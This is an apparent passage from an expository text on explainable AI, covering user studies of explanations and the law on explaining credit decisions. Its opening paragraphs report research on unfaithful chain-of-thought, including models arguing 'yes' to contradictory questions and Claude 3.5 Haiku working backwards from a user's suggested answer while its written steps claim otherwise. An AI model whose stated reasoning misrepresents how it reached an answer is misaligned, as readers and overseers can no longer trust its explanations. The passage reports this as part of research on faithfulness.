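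A model's written reasoning can also contradict itself between two inputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. They found this pattern systematically in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Either argument might convince someone who read it alone, and only comparing the two shows that something other than the stated reasoning influenced the answers.

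An attribution graph can sometimes reveal how a model reached its answer. In one case from Anthropic's companion paper, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so the result was 4. The graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the suggested 4 to get 0.8, the opposite of the order in its written steps.

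A model's counterfactual explanations of its own labels have similar problems. Harry Mayne and colleagues, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), asked language models to classify a case and then change it so that they would give a different label. The models usually succeeded, but with much larger changes than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to make changes too small to alter the label. So if a model writes that it would have cleared payment A had the customer announced her trip, the bank should check by adding the announcement to the description and running the model again.

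## What people learn from these explanations, and what the law asks for

An explanation can match a model perfectly and still be useless to the reader. Experiments have measured whether people who read explanations follow a system's advice, whether they can predict what the system will do, and whether they make better decisions on their own afterwards. These effects don't always occur together, and an explanation may persuade people to agree with a system without teaching them anything about it.

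### Predicting what a system will do

Prediction is a good test of whether someone has learned a covering rule, because a person who knows the rule can apply it to new cases. The early experiments used simple systems. Buijsman cites two studies by Brian Lim and colleagues, from 2009 and 2013, in which people predicted a system's behaviour best after seeing the rules behind its output, or the rules that explained why it hadn't produced a different one. In the 2009 study, which had more than 200 participants, answers to "why?" gave people a better understanding than answers to "why not?", so the more contrastive answer is not always the more useful. This is possibly because a "why not" answer describes an outcome that didn't happen, while the test was about the system in general.

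In another early experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 people to estimate a linear model's output. Participants did better when the model had two features instead of eight and they could see its weights. This is expected, because a linear model's weights are enough to calculate its output.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested 64 people on a network that recognised 20 kinds of object in images. For each of 14 pictures, participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse. They first studied 12 similar pictures, including some the network had got wrong, and half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. The people with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without them 55.1%, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p =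 0.045).

The maps did draw people's attention to the features they highlighted. But even if you know that a network responded to the rails in one picture of a train, you can't tell whether it will recognise a train in the next picture, where the rails are hidden. Alqaraawi and colleagues used an old network design and deliberately kept its accuracy below the best then possible, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Generalising from a map is difficult with other networks too.

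Showing how parts of a picture combine may help more. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) proposes structured attention graphs, which show several small sets of image patches, each enough for the network to assign the label, and how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed. Participants saw either a graph or one of two kinds of saliency map, then predicted the network's response to a new set of patches from the same picture. Those who saw a graph predicted more accurately. The graphs include some information about combinations that a single map leaves out, and the questions were about that information.

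van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples. Forty-five people without diabetes imagined that they had the disease and received advice from a system on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, for instance that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had planned to drink at most one unit of alcohol. A second group saw two past situations, one on each side of the decision boundary, and a third saw no explanation. After 18 practice cases, everyone had to predict the system's advice in 30 new ones and pick the factor that decided it.

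The people who had seen rules were much better at picking the decisive factor. Those who had seen examples did no better than those with no explanation, even though a pair of similar cases with different outcomes seems well suited to a question about two cases. They had to work out the relevant difference for themselves, which was also Miller's complaint about explanations set side by side.

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. But the explanations may also have failed because, as van der Waa and colleagues suggest, each one covered a single decision and left out the reasoning behind it. The system had six rules, and a participant who saw one threshold at a time had to work out the rest. People who had seen rule-based explanations felt that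 they understood the system better, but across participants, this feeling had no detectable relation to how well they did.

Feature-importance lists can create the same false confidence. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for an "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overestimate one's understanding of something complicated until one has to explain it. Forty participants in a supervised study and 107 in an online one played private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a forest of 100 trees and SHAP values for the model's seven features. Participants became less confident that they understood the system after the researchers tested their understanding. According to Buijsman, they generalised from the individual explanations, but usually wrongly.

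Payment A's Shapley values could easily lead someone to make this mistake. Measured against an ordinary domestic payment, they are 1 for foreign origin and 0 for the announcement. Someone who concluded that announcements don't matter would expect the screen to flag payment B too.

### Following advice

In a second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 other people an insulin adviser that was right only two-thirds of the time. During practice, participants found out after each decision whether they had been correct, so they could learn when to distrust the advice. Both rules and examples made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did, whether it was right or wrong. Neither led to significantly more correct decisions.

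This result shows why people's acceptance of advice is a poor measure of the explanation that comes with it. By that measure, both explanations would have looked successful. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, which Alqaraawi and colleagues describe, people used a classifier that highlighted words to help them judge whether reviews were deceptive. The highlighting increased their trust in the classifier's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

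Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even professional data scientists took the charts from explanation tools at face value and missed problems in the data and the model that the charts could have revealed.

### Deciding without the system

The largest recent experiment tested what people could do once help stopped. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. An expert's judgements determined the right answers. Participants did five tasks alone, fourteen with whatever help their group received, and five more alone.

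One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor and group activities. The system recommends Pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in its favour, including its intensity and indoor setting. The contrastive explanation includes the fact that many people would choose resistance training for her, and gives only one reason for recommending Pilates instead, which is that it does more for flexibility.

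To choose this foil, Buçinca and colleagues trained a second model on the answers of people who had worked without help, and used it to predict the most likely human choice other than the system's own. Each exercise's score was a weighted sum, so they subtracted the terms for resistance training from those for Pilates and kept what remained. This is the same calculation as attributing "crow" minus "magpie". A language model then turned the result into sentences.

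The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, adjusted for how well people had done on the first five tasks.

| Help in the middle tasks | Correct during those tasks | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 32 |
| Ordinary explanation | 58 | 39 |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 54 | 41 |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57 | 43 |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 56 | 47 |

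People who saw explanations that contrasted with the choice they were predicted to make did significantly better afterwards than people who saw ordinary explanations. It's less clear that the prediction itself made the difference, because the advantages over explanations that used a random foil or the person's actual choice were not statistically significant. The person's actual choice is the true foil, but people who received the explanation after making their choice felt less competent and less free to decide.

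The contrast with the predicted choice did not make people more critical of bad advice. When the recommendation was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw that contrast or the ordinary explanation. Across all the groups with help, 14% of answers to these questions were correct, compared with 29% among people without help. The study's design may partly explain these results, since whenever the recommendation was wrong, the predicted alternative was even worse.

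This is the best evidence so far that contrastive explanations help people, but the participants learned which exercises suit whom, and nobody tested whether they could predict the system's output. They learned useful lessons because the explanations relied on weights fitted to an expert's judgements. If a bank's screening system followed a mistaken rule, its staff might learn the mistake from equally clear explanations. The experiment also covered only one task, and it measured skill immediately after practice, so the benefit may not last.

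### Traced paths have not had a comparable test

None of these experiments compared showing people the internal paths behind two outcomes with showing them an importance list. The earlier studies of contrastive heat maps and word lists compared importance lists with one another. Marks and colleagues used named internal features to repair their classifier of nurses and professors, which shows that a knowledgeable reader can act on such features. However, they had no comparison group working from importance lists.

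An experiment that tested only predictions of the payment screen's labels could wrongly suggest that paths are useless. Networks 1 and 2 give the same labels, so the paths could not help participants more than the rule "flag mismatches" does. In a fair test, participants would predict what happens to payment B if a fault holds a particular hidden unit at zero. The paths should help an engineer predict this, and neither the rule nor an importance list contains the answer.

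### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Legal rules on explanation are older than most of these methods, and they require much less than a traced path. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The rule doesn't protect the customer in case A, because a card issuer's refusal to authorise a single purchase does not normally count as a refusal of credit.

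The official commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons from a credit-scoring system. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average comes from applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark in one method, and from all applicants in the other.

The choice can change the reason. Suppose the pass mark is 100 points and an applicant scores 70.

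| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely accepted | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Income | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Years in current job | 15 | 22 | 24 |
| Total | 70 | 102 | 114 |

Her largest shortfall is on her repayment record (20 points) when she is compared with barely accepted applicants, and on income (25 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Both reasons are true, and the commentary allows the lender to give either. Her repayment record comes closer to explaining why the lender refused her and accepted people who only just qualified, which is probably what she wants to know.

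Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a linear model. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results. For a non-linear model, a lender might use Shapley values with one of these groups as the baseline, although their averaging can hide information.

Regulation B requires lenders to disclose only part of the input difference. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if the applicant can't tell from it whether she has lived at her address for too short a time. The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. These provisions don't give applicants a right to the covering rule or the path.

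### Automated decisions in the European Union

European data protection law requires more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated creditworthiness assessment.

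The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had defended as sufficient for contesting a decision.

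The judgment therefore clearly extends to the input difference, although the comparison may be with an imagined version of the same person rather than another customer. Its reference to the principles actually applied suggests that an explanation should also give something closer to a covering rule. If a lender's model treated a feature the way the payment screen treats announcements, a single counterfactual would be true but would hardly convey the principle. However, the Court didn't require a complete rule, and because it rejected step-by-step descriptions, a person probably couldn't demand the path difference. A company running network 1 and one running network 2 could meet the requirement with the same explanation.

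Explaining why two actual people got different outcomes may also disclose one person's data to the other. A lender explaining why it refused one applicant and accepted her colleague might have to reveal the colleague's income. The Court held that when an explanation would involve trade secrets or protected data about third parties, the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Under Regulation B, lenders compare the applicant with the average of a group, which largely avoids this problem.

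Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to clear and meaningful explanations from the organisation of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when the organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, but the credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A refused loan could therefore qualify, while the flag on payment A probably would not.

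The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Since the GDPR covers fully automated decisions, Article 86 matters most when an employee makes the final decision with a system's help. Its "role in the decision-making procedure" refers to how the organisation used the system, not to the steps inside the model. The "main elements of the decision" would probably include the most important inputs, and so part of the input difference, but the article doesn't mention an alternative outcome or a comparison case. Its wording doesn't clearly require a covering rule, let alone a path difference.

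Article 86 of the Act, which gives the right to an explanation, was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so it is unclear whether the postponement affects it. Until that is settled, a refused applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.
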